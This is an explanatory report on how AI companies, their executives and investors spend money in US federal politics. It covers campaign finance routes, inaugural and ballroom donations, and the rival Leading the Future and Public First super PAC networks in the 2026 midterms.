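# Political spending by AI companies in Washington: does it buy influence or provoke a backlash?

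## The legal routes from an AI company to a federal official

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, their executives and their investors have given money to President Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, to other causes he favours, and to political committees active in the 2026 congressional elections. Two rival networks dominated this election spending. Leading the Future gets most of its money from the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It favours light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state AI laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from the AI company Anthropic, favours stronger safeguards.

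Some people who follow political spending by AI companies say it buys favour, meaning official decisions that benefit a donor and that officials would not have made without the donation. Others say it provokes a backlash, meaning a loss of votes, customers, staff or policy goals that the spending itself causes. Testing either claim requires knowing whose money went where, what it could lawfully pay for, and who knew about it.

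### What a company may give

A corporation may not give money from its treasury to a federal candidate or party, but individuals may give up to a limit. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, adjusts several of these limits for inflation every two years. According to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a person may give a candidate $3,500 per election. Primaries and general elections count separately, so the usual total is $7,000. A person may also give $44,300 a year to each national party committee, and more to special party accounts for conventions, legal proceedings and buildings.

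Four routes remain open to the company itself. It may set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from employees and gives them to candidates. The company may pay the PAC's running costs, but the money for candidates must come from what the law calls a restricted class. This is typically senior executives and eligible employees, as the lawyer Llewelyn Engel explains in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026). Each employee may give the PAC $5,000 a year, and an established PAC may give a candidate $5,000 per election. Anthropic registered a PAC called AnthroPAC in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

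The company may also give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Uncoordinated spending that urges a vote for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure.

Under the Federal Election Campaign Act, which sets most of these rules, PACs and super PACs must name anyone who gives them more than $200 in a year. They report monthly or quarterly in an election year, and quarterly filers report only twice in other years. A committee active in a general election also reports 12 days before the vote, covering gifts up to the 20th day before it, and again 30 days after the vote. A super PAC must report independent expenditures faster, within 48 hours if they total $10,000 or more on a race, and within 24 hours if they total $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before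 the vote.

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit does not have to publish the names of its donors, and political spending through such groups is called dark money. The nonprofit can give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor instead of the original source, as the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* explains. Supporting or opposing candidates cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. Lawyers have usually taken this to mean that it must spend less than half its money on such work, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Ads that praise a politician without asking for a vote may not count toward this limit. For example, Public First's nonprofit ran ads telling New Jersey voters to call Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urge him to stand strong for AI safeguards.

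The last route is the inaugural committee, the private body that pays for a president's inauguration. Any person or corporation except a foreign national may give any amount, according to the FEC's *Inaugural committee reports*. The committee must name donors of $200 or more by the 90th day after the ceremony, which in 2025 fell on 20 April. Congress pays only for municipal services around the event, so donations cover the rest. Earlier presidents set their own limits. George W. Bush capped individual gifts at $250,000 and Barack Obama at $50,000 in 2009, while Trump set no cap, according to *The Impact of Big Money and Secret Spending on Trump’s Second Inauguration* by the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group. The center has also complained that the public cannot see how inaugural committees spend their money. After Trump's first inauguration, its *$26 Million Payment Shows Importance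 of Presidential Inaugural Committees Disclosing Their Donors* questioned why almost $26 million had gone to a newly formed company with connections to the president's relatives.

### Super PACs and the legal meaning of corruption

Until 2010, federal law barred corporations from spending their own funds even on independent advertising that urged people to vote for or against a candidate. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, challenged the ban because it wanted to offer a film critical of Hillary Clinton on video-on-demand during the 2008 primaries. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in January 2010. According to Justia's *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the majority reasoned that political speech keeps its constitutional protection when a corporation pays for it, and that independent spending does not give rise to corruption. The ruling left in place the ban on direct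 corporate contributions to candidates and upheld rules requiring advertisers to disclose their funders.

Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 annual cap on what a person could give to a group that makes only independent expenditures. SpeechNow was an association that planned to collect money from individuals for such spending. According to the FEC's summary (2010), the judges argued that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else, so the government has no interest that could justify a cap. They kept the duty to register and report. Super PACs grew out of this decision and *Citizens United*, which had let corporations spend without limit.

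Both rulings depend on a narrow definition of corruption. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, the Supreme Court has treated limits on political spending as limits on speech, which the government must justify. The Court accepts only one justification, preventing quid pro quo corruption (the exchange of money for a specific official act) or its appearance. It does not accept reducing the amount of money in politics or evening out the influence of rich and poor. A wider definition of corruption would include gratitude, influence and access, meaning a meeting or hearing with an official that may or may not lead to a favourable decision. The Court considers these part of ordinary democratic life, in which people support candidates who agree with them and expect those candidates to respond. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Citizens United*, thought the Court's definition too narrow. He foresaw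 interest groups using threats of hostile advertising to get what they wanted from politicians. If such a threat works, the group does not need to buy the advertising, so it has no spending to report.

A donation can be lawful and still buy influence in the everyday sense, so the absence of a bribery case is weak evidence that it bought none.

The Supreme Court applied the narrow definition again on 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*. It voted six to three to strike down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. For a Senate race, those limits had ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million, depending on the state. Parties may now spend any amount on advertising they plan with a candidate. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that a party can now serve as "an alternative checking account for a campaign".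 By her figures, which Ballotpedia quotes, a donor could give as much as half a million dollars through a party to cover a candidate's bills, compared with $7,000 directly.

The ruling changes little directly for AI companies. According to the law firm Covington's client note, *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), it leaves in place the limits on corporate PACs and on individual donations to candidates and parties, as well as corporations' freedom to fund outside groups. It benefits wealthy individuals, including AI executives and investors, because their party donations can now do more for a particular candidate. The majority relied on two remaining safeguards, disclosure and the rule against earmarking, which treats a party donation directed to one candidate as a gift to that candidate. It dismissed worries about weak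 enforcement as a matter for the executive branch, although the FEC did not have enough members to enforce anything on the day of the ruling.

### The ban on federal contractors

Several AI developers sell to the federal government, and federal contractors face a stricter rule. The FEC's *Federal government contractors* describes a ban on giving to any party, committee or federal candidate, or to anyone "for any political purpose or use". The ban starts when the government requests proposals or when negotiations begin, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is complete or the negotiations end. The FEC has advised that super PACs may not take contractors' money. The ban doesn't cover state and local elections. It also seems not to cover donations to inaugural committees, even of $1 million, because the FEC's *Donations to the Inaugural Committee* (2012) mentions no restriction in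 campaign finance law except the one on foreign nationals.

In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the ban on federal contractors' contributions to candidates and parties. It did not rule on contributions to super PACs, according to Genova Burns' *DC Circuit Upholds Federal Contractor Pay-to-Play Ban* (2015).

Companies have gotten around the ban by having one subsidiary hold the contract and another make the donation. In 2014 the FEC dismissed a complaint against the oil company Chevron on this ground. The case of the private prison company GEO Group was harder, because the FEC's own lawyers doubted that its donating subsidiary was separate from its contracting business. The commissioners split three to three in 2021, which ended the matter. According to Doyle's *FEC Eases Federal Contractors-Turned-Political Donors’ Path*, the Republican commissioners held that the ban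 applies only to the corporate entity that signs the contract, and they doubted that it could constitutionally cover super PACs at all. Two of the Democratic commissioners answered that the ban exists to keep political money out of contract awards.

When the FEC has acted, it has imposed fines well below the size of the gift.

| Contractor | Gift to a super PAC | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Suffolk Construction | $200,000 | $34,000 |
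| Hamilton Company | $300,000 | $56,000 |
| AshBritt | $500,000 | $125,000 |

The record does not fit well with Engel's claim that regulators and courts still enforce the ban strictly. The FEC does not search campaign reports for contractors' gifts and relies on outside groups to find them and file complaints, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Guarding Against Pay-to-Play in Federal Contracts*. The Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025) identified several contractors, including Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, that had given to national political committees in 2025, either directly or through another corporate arm. The timing of a gift can also make a breach hard to detect. The chip maker AMD gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, and later entered a $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership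 with the Department of Energy. The ban would apply only if negotiations had already begun when AMD gave, and the public record does not show whether they had.

For most of the 2026 campaign the FEC could not punish violations, although the Justice Department could still prosecute deliberate ones as crimes. The six-member commission needs four commissioners to hold a meeting, issue an advisory opinion or approve an enforcement action, and it lost that quorum in the spring of 2025. By December 2026 it had two commissioners and more than 300 unresolved enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Staff kept publishing donors' reports throughout. The Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December on two Republican nominees who would restore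 the quorum. The commission would then have four members, and any one of them could block a case because it needs four votes to act.

### Whose money it is

The contractor ban applies to the company, but its officers, employees and shareholders may still give their own money to candidates within the usual limits and to super PACs without limit, as long as the company does not reimburse them. An AI company's president, founder or large investor can therefore lawfully fund a super PAC even when the company may not.

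Press reports often fail to distinguish between these donors, partly because campaign filings list each individual's employer. The Brockmans gave their own money to Leading the Future, so a headline that credits the gifts to OpenAI is inaccurate. Andreessen Horowitz's founders are investors with stakes in many technology companies, so their aims may differ from those of any single AI developer.

Many news outlets made the opposite mistake about Public First. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, which brought the company under the contractor ban. Anthropic then gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit, and the outlets assumed that the money would pay for election advertising. When Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban, an Anthropic spokesperson disclosed that the company had barred the nonprofit from using the money to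 influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the earlier reports, and the impression of a rich backer probably helped the group. The gift can still increase election spending, because under the usual reading of the tax rule, each dollar that a nonprofit spends on public education allows it to spend nearly another dollar, from other donors, on candidates.

These distinctions determine which gifts are legal, but officials may not care much about them. A member of Congress who benefits from a founder's super PAC gift knows which company the founder runs. The distinctions also matter for judging any backlash, since customers and staff may hold a company responsible for money it never gave.

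### Following $1 million

Suppose an AI company without federal contracts has $1 million to spend. The table shows the result for each route and includes a line for an executive who gives personally. The super PAC gift is dated 15 October 2026, and the inaugural gift is dated early January 2025.

| Route | How much can go | What the public learns, and when | What it may pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
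| Treasury to a candidate | Nothing | – | – |
| Company PAC | Running costs only; 200 employees giving $5,000 each could supply $1 million for candidates | Employees' names, in the PAC's regular reports | Gifts of up to $5,000 per candidate per election |
| Super PAC | All of it | The company's name, on 3 December 2026 | Advertising and other independent spending for or against candidates |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | All of it | Usually nothing, unless the company announces the gift | Lobbying, public education and a minority share of election work |
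| Inaugural committee | All of it | The company's name, by 20 April 2025 | Inaugural events |
| Executive to a candidate | $7,000 | The executive's name and employer, in the candidate's reports | The campaign's own costs |

The disclosure rules leave a gap just before an election. The last report before the election of 3 November 2026 covered gifts only up to 14 October. If someone first gave to a super PAC after that date, voters would see its advertisements but could not identify that donor until a month after they had voted. Disclosure of what super PACs buy has gaps too. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had hidden their real suppliers behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

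Officials can learn of a gift without waiting for a disclosure report, because a donor is free to tell the politician who benefits from it. This is true even of gifts to nonprofits, including those gifts that voters will never hear about.

### The selection problem

Even complete disclosure would not show what a donation achieved. Donors mostly give to officials who already agree with them (the selection problem), so an official's agreement after a gift does not show that the gift caused it.

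Donations can match votes perfectly without changing any of them. For example, a committee of ten might be due to vote on preemption, with six members who opposed state AI laws before any AI donor supported them and four who favoured such laws. A donor who wants preemption spends $1 million to help the six. All six then vote for the bill, and the other four vote against it. The figures would be the same if the donor had bought all six votes.

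The donor may still have gained something, because the $1 million could have helped some of the six win their seats. In that case the money changed who held the seats without changing any member's opinion. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to compare officials who held the same views beforehand and differed only in the support they received.

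## Gifts to the inauguration and to other causes of the president

Companies began giving to Trump's second inauguration after he had won the 2024 election, so they could not have been trying to help an ally win, as campaign donors may be. They might have wanted access or favour, hoped to avoid punishment, or followed a custom of giving to every new president.

### How much the inaugural committee raised

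The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee first reported its donors on 20 April 2025, the legal deadline. It had taken in nearly $245.3 million and refunded a little more than $6 million, which left $239 million. Most news reports gave this net figure, including *Donald Trump raised nearly $240 million for his inauguration*, by Schouten, Wright and Matthews for CNN. The committee later corrected its figures, and the FEC's *Trump Vance Inaugural Committee, Inc* now shows $247.7 million in donations and $6.2 million in refunds, or about $241.5 million net.

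Trump's first inauguration raised $107 million in 2017, a record at the time. Joe Biden's raised nearly $62 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept the festivities small. Barack Obama's first, in 2009, may be a better comparison, and it raised roughly $54 million. Steve Kerrigan, who oversaw both of Obama's inaugural committees, told Schouten and colleagues that this was enough for ten official balls (Trump's second inauguration had three), an expanded parade and a concert at the Lincoln Memorial.

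Even allowing for inflation, Trump's committee probably raised far more than the events cost. It does not have to report the surplus, which a person close to Trump's fundraising expected to go to his presidential library. The attorney general of Washington, DC, alleged that Trump's 2017 inaugural committee had overpaid for space at a hotel that his company then owned. The committee and the company paid $750,000 to settle the case and denied wrongdoing.

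Press counts of donors who gave $1 million or more to Trump's inauguration differ widely. American Democracy Minute reported 61 (*61 Individual and Corporate Donors Gave $1M or More to Trump’s Inaugural*, 2025). Yahoo Finance's *Chicken, crypto and Nvidia* gives nearly 140, out of more than 650 donors, and Schouten and colleagues found more than 130 donations of that size.

The committee's records support the higher figures. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025), as amended in July 2025, lists donors alphabetically, and six of the first 29 gave $1 million. That is about one in five, as is 140 out of 650, whereas 61 out of 650 is fewer than one in ten. Schouten and colleagues also calculate that gifts of $1 million or more supplied about 60% of the money. If only 61 donors had supplied that share, they would have given an average of about $2.4 million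 each, but the usual sum was $1 million.

### Which AI companies and executives gave

Most of the large technology companies gave from their own treasuries. At a few, the chief executive gave instead.

| Company | Who gave | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | The company | $1 million |
| Amazon | The company | About $1.9 million |
| Apple | Tim Cook, then chief executive | $1 million |
| Google | The company | $1 million |
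| Meta | The company | $1 million |
| Microsoft | The company | $1 million |
| Nvidia | The company | $1 million |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | $1 million |
| Palantir | Alexander Karp, chief executive | $1 million |
| Perplexity | The company | $1 million planned |
| X | The company | $1 million |

The amended report confirms the gifts from Adobe and Altman and $1 million of Amazon's gift. Schouten and colleagues found the gifts from Meta and Nvidia in the April version. The sums for Google and Microsoft come from GZERO Media, and the sum for Cook comes from American Democracy Minute. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, told Fortune in December 2024 that it planned to give (Botros 2024, *Tech giants, Wall Street, and corporate elite are pouring millions*). The committee also recorded a gift on 8 January 2025 from Anthropic, which later backed Public First. Anthropic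 gave to the same inauguration as the companies and executives that want lighter regulation.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Botros that Altman's gift was personal. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, reportedly gave through the company instead. Uber and its chief executive both gave $1 million.

The inaugural committee's April filing misreported several of these donors' gifts. *Discrepancies in campaign finance filings for President Trump's inauguration should concern lawmakers*, by the political reform group Issue One in The Reform Compass, lists the errors. The committee left out $1 million from X, nearly $900,000 from Amazon and $250,000 from Microsoft, and it attributed Karp's $1 million to an accounting firm. In all, it underreported its donations by nearly $3 million and named the wrong donor for at least five gifts. By September 2025 it had filed seven amended reports, which corrected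 the entries for X, Amazon and Karp.

Journalists and watchdogs found many of these errors by comparing the committee's list with reports that companies must file with Congress. NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump’s Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and General Motors each told Congress of larger gifts than the committee had listed. The FEC had no quorum, so it could not audit the committee.

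Microsoft doubled its gift between Trump's first inauguration and his second, and Google more than tripled its own. In 2017 Microsoft gave $500,000, half of it in products and services, and Google gave $285,000, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation. Many companies tried to keep their distance from Trump in public that year, but before the 2025 inauguration companies announced their gifts months before the committee had to name its donors, as GZERO Media pointed out. Announcing a gift early makes sure that the president-elect hears about it.

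Cryptocurrency firms and their leaders gave $18 million, according to *Crypto firms gave $18M to Trump's inauguration* (Weiss, 2025), more than the AI companies and executives in the table, who gave about $11 million. The largest single donor was Pilgrim's Pride, a poultry producer, which gave $5 million.

### What donors received at once

The committee planned to give donors of more than $1 million access to six events. These included the swearing-in, a "candlelight dinner" with Donald and Melania Trump, and a dinner with JD and Usha Vance, according to *Trump’s inauguration is reportedly sold out of VIP tickets* (Smith, 2025). Donors were offered similar packages in 2017, when those who gave $1 million could expect four tickets to a luncheon with Cabinet appointees and congressional leaders, and those who gave $500,000 could attend a candlelight dinner with Trump and Mike Pence.

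By 9 January 2025 the committee had run out of room. It put some people who had given more than $1 million on waiting lists, and some risked getting no VIP tickets. Fundraisers stopped offering the packages and took down donation links, but a spokesperson said people could still contribute. Some donors gave millions anyway, knowing they would not get a seat or a dinner. They may have valued the president's goodwill more than the events.

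Bezos, Cook, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and X's owner, Elon Musk, sat near Trump as he took the oath, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million*. Cook himself and the other men's companies had each given at least $1 million. But more than 130 donors had given that much, and very few of them sat there. Trump might have invited these men without a donation, because they run some of the world's largest companies.

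Reports also disagree about why the committee returned $6.2 million. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump’s $239 Million Inauguration Was Officially the Biggest Presidential Suck-Up*, citing the New York Times, attributes the refunds to events so full that seven-figure donors could not get in. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found that more than half of the refunded money had ties to foreign entities, so the ban on foreign donations may explain those refunds. Each explanation may be true of some donors, but crowding is unlikely to account for most of the money.

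### The White House ballroom

Technology companies have since committed much larger sums to the ballroom Trump is building where the East Wing of the White House stood. Trump says private donors, not taxpayers, will pay for it, according to PBS News' *Who's paying for Trump's $300 million ballroom?* (2025). In October 2025 the White House named 37 donors, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but did not say how much each had given.

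The sums became public a year later, when the Washington Post obtained an internal fundraising spreadsheet. It lists 67 donations of at least $10,000, worth $333 million in total, up to late September 2026. Ewall-Wice (2026), in *Trump’s Suck-Up Ballroom Donors Are Finally Unmasked*, gives the main entries:

- Nvidia and Apple, $25 million each
- Google, $22 million
- Microsoft and Palantir, $10 million each
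- Amazon, Meta, Cisco and ServiceNow, $5 million each

Nvidia, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Palantir, Amazon and Meta account for $102 million of this. These companies or their chief executives had given about $8 million to the inauguration. Technology companies and executives together committed more than $126 million, or 38% of the total, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a statement from a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The cryptocurrency industry, which had outspent AI companies on the inauguration, committed $18 million.

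Some of this money may not have been paid. The Post's report, quoted at length in *Secret Documents Reveal Donors Behind $330 Million for Trump's Ballroom* (Gruber, 2026), describes the largest sums as commitments. At least one donor is paying in instalments. She pledged $2.5 million and paid $835,000 of it in October 2025.

Google's $22 million for the ballroom also differs from the other sums because it comes from the settlement of a lawsuit that Trump brought after YouTube suspended his account. Google might never have given the money otherwise, so the payment is better evidence that a president can get money from a company than that the company was trying to buy influence.

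*Leaked list shows what Microsoft, Amazon and other tech giants are giving* (Bishop, 2026) reports that campaign finance limits and disclosure rules do not apply to ballroom gifts. The money goes to a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, and from there to a White House account that Trump directly controls, according to the Tech Oversight Project. Trump's top campaign fundraiser is the main contact on the pledge form.

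About half of the donated money came from companies that held federal contracts during Trump's second term, or from their executives, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post says*.

The public learned only from the leak that Nvidia was one of the two largest corporate donors. The White House had left the company off its list of 37, and Nvidia had asked for anonymity, according to the Tech Oversight Project. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, gave $1 million on the same condition. Donors who requested anonymity gave at least $77 million, nearly a quarter of the total. When Ewall-Wice asked about the leaked list, the White House declined to discuss private donations and promised to pursue the leaker.

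### MAGA Inc. and its undisclosed partner

The largest known personal gift from an AI executive to one of Trump's political groups is Greg Brockman's $25 million to the super PAC MAGA Inc. The gift equals Nvidia's commitment to the ballroom and is 25 times what AMD gave to MAGA Inc. Brockman also helps to fund Leading the Future.

In February 2026 the Brennan Center reported that 96% of MAGA Inc.'s money had come from donors of $1 million or more. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term, but a gift to MAGA Inc. can still pay for advertising in other races and add to his influence over Republicans who want the group's support. Unlike a gift to the ballroom, it could therefore reflect an ordinary wish to see one party win.

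MAGA Inc. had to report Brockman's gift, but its affiliated nonprofit, Securing American Greatness, can keep its donors secret. The nonprofit can therefore take money from interests that want access without the controversy of openly paying for it, according to a New York Times report excerpted in beSpacific's *Donor List Suggests Scale of Trump’s Pay-for-Access Operation* (2025). Fundraisers and lobbyists have also directed donors to less political causes. After a representative of a video game company attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, the lobbyist who had arranged the invitation brokered a $200,000 gift from the company to the White House Historical Association.

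Some of these gifts are better documented than others. Official filings record the gifts to the inauguration and to MAGA Inc., although the inaugural filings needed correcting. The ballroom figures come from a leaked spreadsheet. No public record shows whether any AI company has given to Securing American Greatness, so the companies may have given more than is known.

### Why the donors gave

Few AI donors have said why they gave. Altman said he was eager to help America stay ahead and that Trump would lead the country into the age of AI. Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, told Botros that the company wanted to build a relationship with the new administration. He also hoped for a level playing field and no regulatory capture (an industry's control of its own regulators). He added that Perplexity did not exist during Trump's first term, so unlike other technology donors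 it was not "mending a frayed relationship".

The New York Times reported that Meta and Amazon had both angered Trump in the past and wanted to repair relations with him. Trump had threatened to jail Zuckerberg for life, and Meta was among the first companies to give. Neither company answered Botros's request for comment.

Other companies say such gifts are customary. AT&T gave nearly $2.1 million in cash and services to Trump's 2017 inauguration while it was seeking approval for a merger. Its spokesman told Reuters (2017) that the company had contributed to inaugurations for many years, and it had given $4.6 million to Obama's in 2013. More than a dozen of the donors who gave at least $1 million to Trump's 2025 committee had also given to Biden's, according to The Independent's *Brazilian meat company and a mysterious family trust among the top donors*.

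Custom can explain why Microsoft and Google gave in 2025, but not why they gave so much more than in 2017. They may have been matching their competitors. Once several technology companies had announced gifts of $1 million, a smaller gift could have looked like a snub.

There is no comparable custom for the ballroom. Nvidia said that it was proud to give to a nonpartisan trust and that its support for the United States was separate from its business interests. The request for anonymity makes good publicity an unlikely motive. It could reflect generosity, or an attempt to please the president without attracting criticism, since his fundraisers knew who had given.

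Critics see the gifts as tribute. Sludge's *The Known Trump Inaugural Donors* (2025) uses that word for the inaugural donations and describes the companies as competing for favourable treatment. Max Stier, head of the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, told Schouten and colleagues that inaugural fundraising lets moneyed interests "curry favor" with a new president. The Tech Oversight Project claims that technology companies funded the ballroom "fully expecting a return on their investment". Public Citizen, a liberal-leaning watchdog group, emphasised instead that some of the biggest inaugural donors had long criticised Trump and now seemed afraid of retribution.

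A company that gives in hope is trying to influence the president, while a company that gives in fear is already under the president's influence and may gain nothing except being left alone. Both gifts would appear in the records as the same $1 million. Tallies of donors who later benefited, such as a searchable website that Sludge (2025) describes, cannot separate the two motives either, because a donor whose investigation was dropped could have given for either reason.

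## How the AI super PACs raise and spend their money

The two main AI super PAC networks publish their policy aims, so outsiders can compare what their donors paid for with what those donors later got. Donors to Trump's inauguration and ballroom seldom said what they wanted.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC in August 2025. By 31 March 2026 it had received $75.5 million, nearly all of it from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. Greg and Anna Brockman had given $12.5 million each, and Perplexity had added $100,000.

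Some sources give a total of $125 million instead. Campaign Legal Center (2026), in a complaint to the FEC, lists $50 million from the two founders and another $50 million from their firm. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, also gives $125 million. Both seem to count the founders' $50 million twice. By Koltai's figures, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by shortly before the election, so it would have had about $70 million left if it had raised $125 million. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

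Leading the Future mostly passes its money to other groups, which buy the advertising. Its two main arms are American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. They also raise a little money themselves. A company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000. Leading the Future sent $3 million to a Florida state committee that has supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

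The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements that mainly favour federal over state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, NOTUS reports. Wired found that Build American AI was also paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry.

The network wants a single national rulebook that would preempt state AI laws, but Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, denies that it opposes all state laws, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). He points out that it supported New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. But it did so only after the governor had weakened the act, and it spent about $8 million against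 Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for a stricter version. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had earlier supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as Fortune (2025) reported. It would have blocked state laws whether or not Congress replaced them.

### Public First

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. The nonprofit Public First Action leads the network and funds three super PACs. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is one of its leaders.

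| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Lead organisation | A super PAC, which names its donors | A nonprofit, which does not have to |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Money it received from the network | $20 million | $8.2 million |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Money it received from the network | $20 million | $19.4 million |
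| Other federal groups | Build American AI, a nonprofit | Public First PAC, for both parties |

The sums come from Koltai's reading of the last filings before the election.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic still bars the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

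Public First Action has nevertheless passed $24.3 million to its super PACs. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, all of that money came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had donated, but he did not name them.

Public First PAC must disclose its direct donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million of his own money in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. The PAC can spend these personal gifts on election advertising.

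Voters can therefore trace almost all of Leading the Future's election advertising to the donors who paid for it, but only a small part of Public First's. This is awkward for Public First, which campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent.

Public First wants to preserve the states' power to regulate AI and to protect whistleblowers who expose dangerous activity at AI companies. It would also require developers of advanced AI to notify the authorities of their work in advance. Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws, and the two networks disagree mainly about how strict that law would have to be. Both favour protections for children online.

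### Meta, the White House and Elon Musk

Meta has focused on state politics. It funds super PACs in Texas and California and, along with Google, supports another focused on California's legislature, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). One Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas. Totals for congressional races do not include this money.

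White House adviser David Sacks supports Innovation Council Action, another nonprofit. It planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Leading the Future, by contrast, planned to support candidates of both parties, which irked the White House, NBC News reported in October 2025.

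Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, spent more than either network. His super PAC, America PAC, spent $86.7 million on general election races for Congress that had been decided by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). In *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (2026), the newsletter writer Ariella Steinhorn puts his midterm spending at $446 million, which may include gifts to other political groups. Musk also owns businesses outside AI and takes positions on many other issues, so it would be misleading to treat all this money as an attempt to influence AI policy.

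### How the networks pick their races

Leading the Future set out to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, whose largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz. Public First uses many of the same methods.

The networks begin by announcing a large fund. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million, according to press reports. It later said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and by April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates. But in their filings, the super PAC and its affiliates reported raising only $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Unpaid pledges or gifts to Build American AI could explain the gap. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, a figure that outsiders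 cannot check either.

A large fund can influence politicians before the network spends any of it. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that has spent heavily and is likely to do so again, and may be afraid to anger it.

The networks then look for primaries in safe seats where the incumbent is not running. No candidate has an incumbent's advantage, and whoever wins the nomination will almost certainly win in November. A donor can therefore help choose a member of Congress without paying for a general election campaign.

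Sledge found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 6.5% of the $777.4 million in outside spending that PaidForPolitics counts in congressional primaries. They supplied well under 1% of the $3.2 billion it counts in general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election in all, mostly in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

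Most of their advertisements are not about AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks often adapted their message to each party's voters. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission praised a Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms also ran advertisements that supported or criticised Trump, depending on the audience. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups in the Illinois Democratic primaries promised to fight the Trump administration and only occasionally referred to their own industries.

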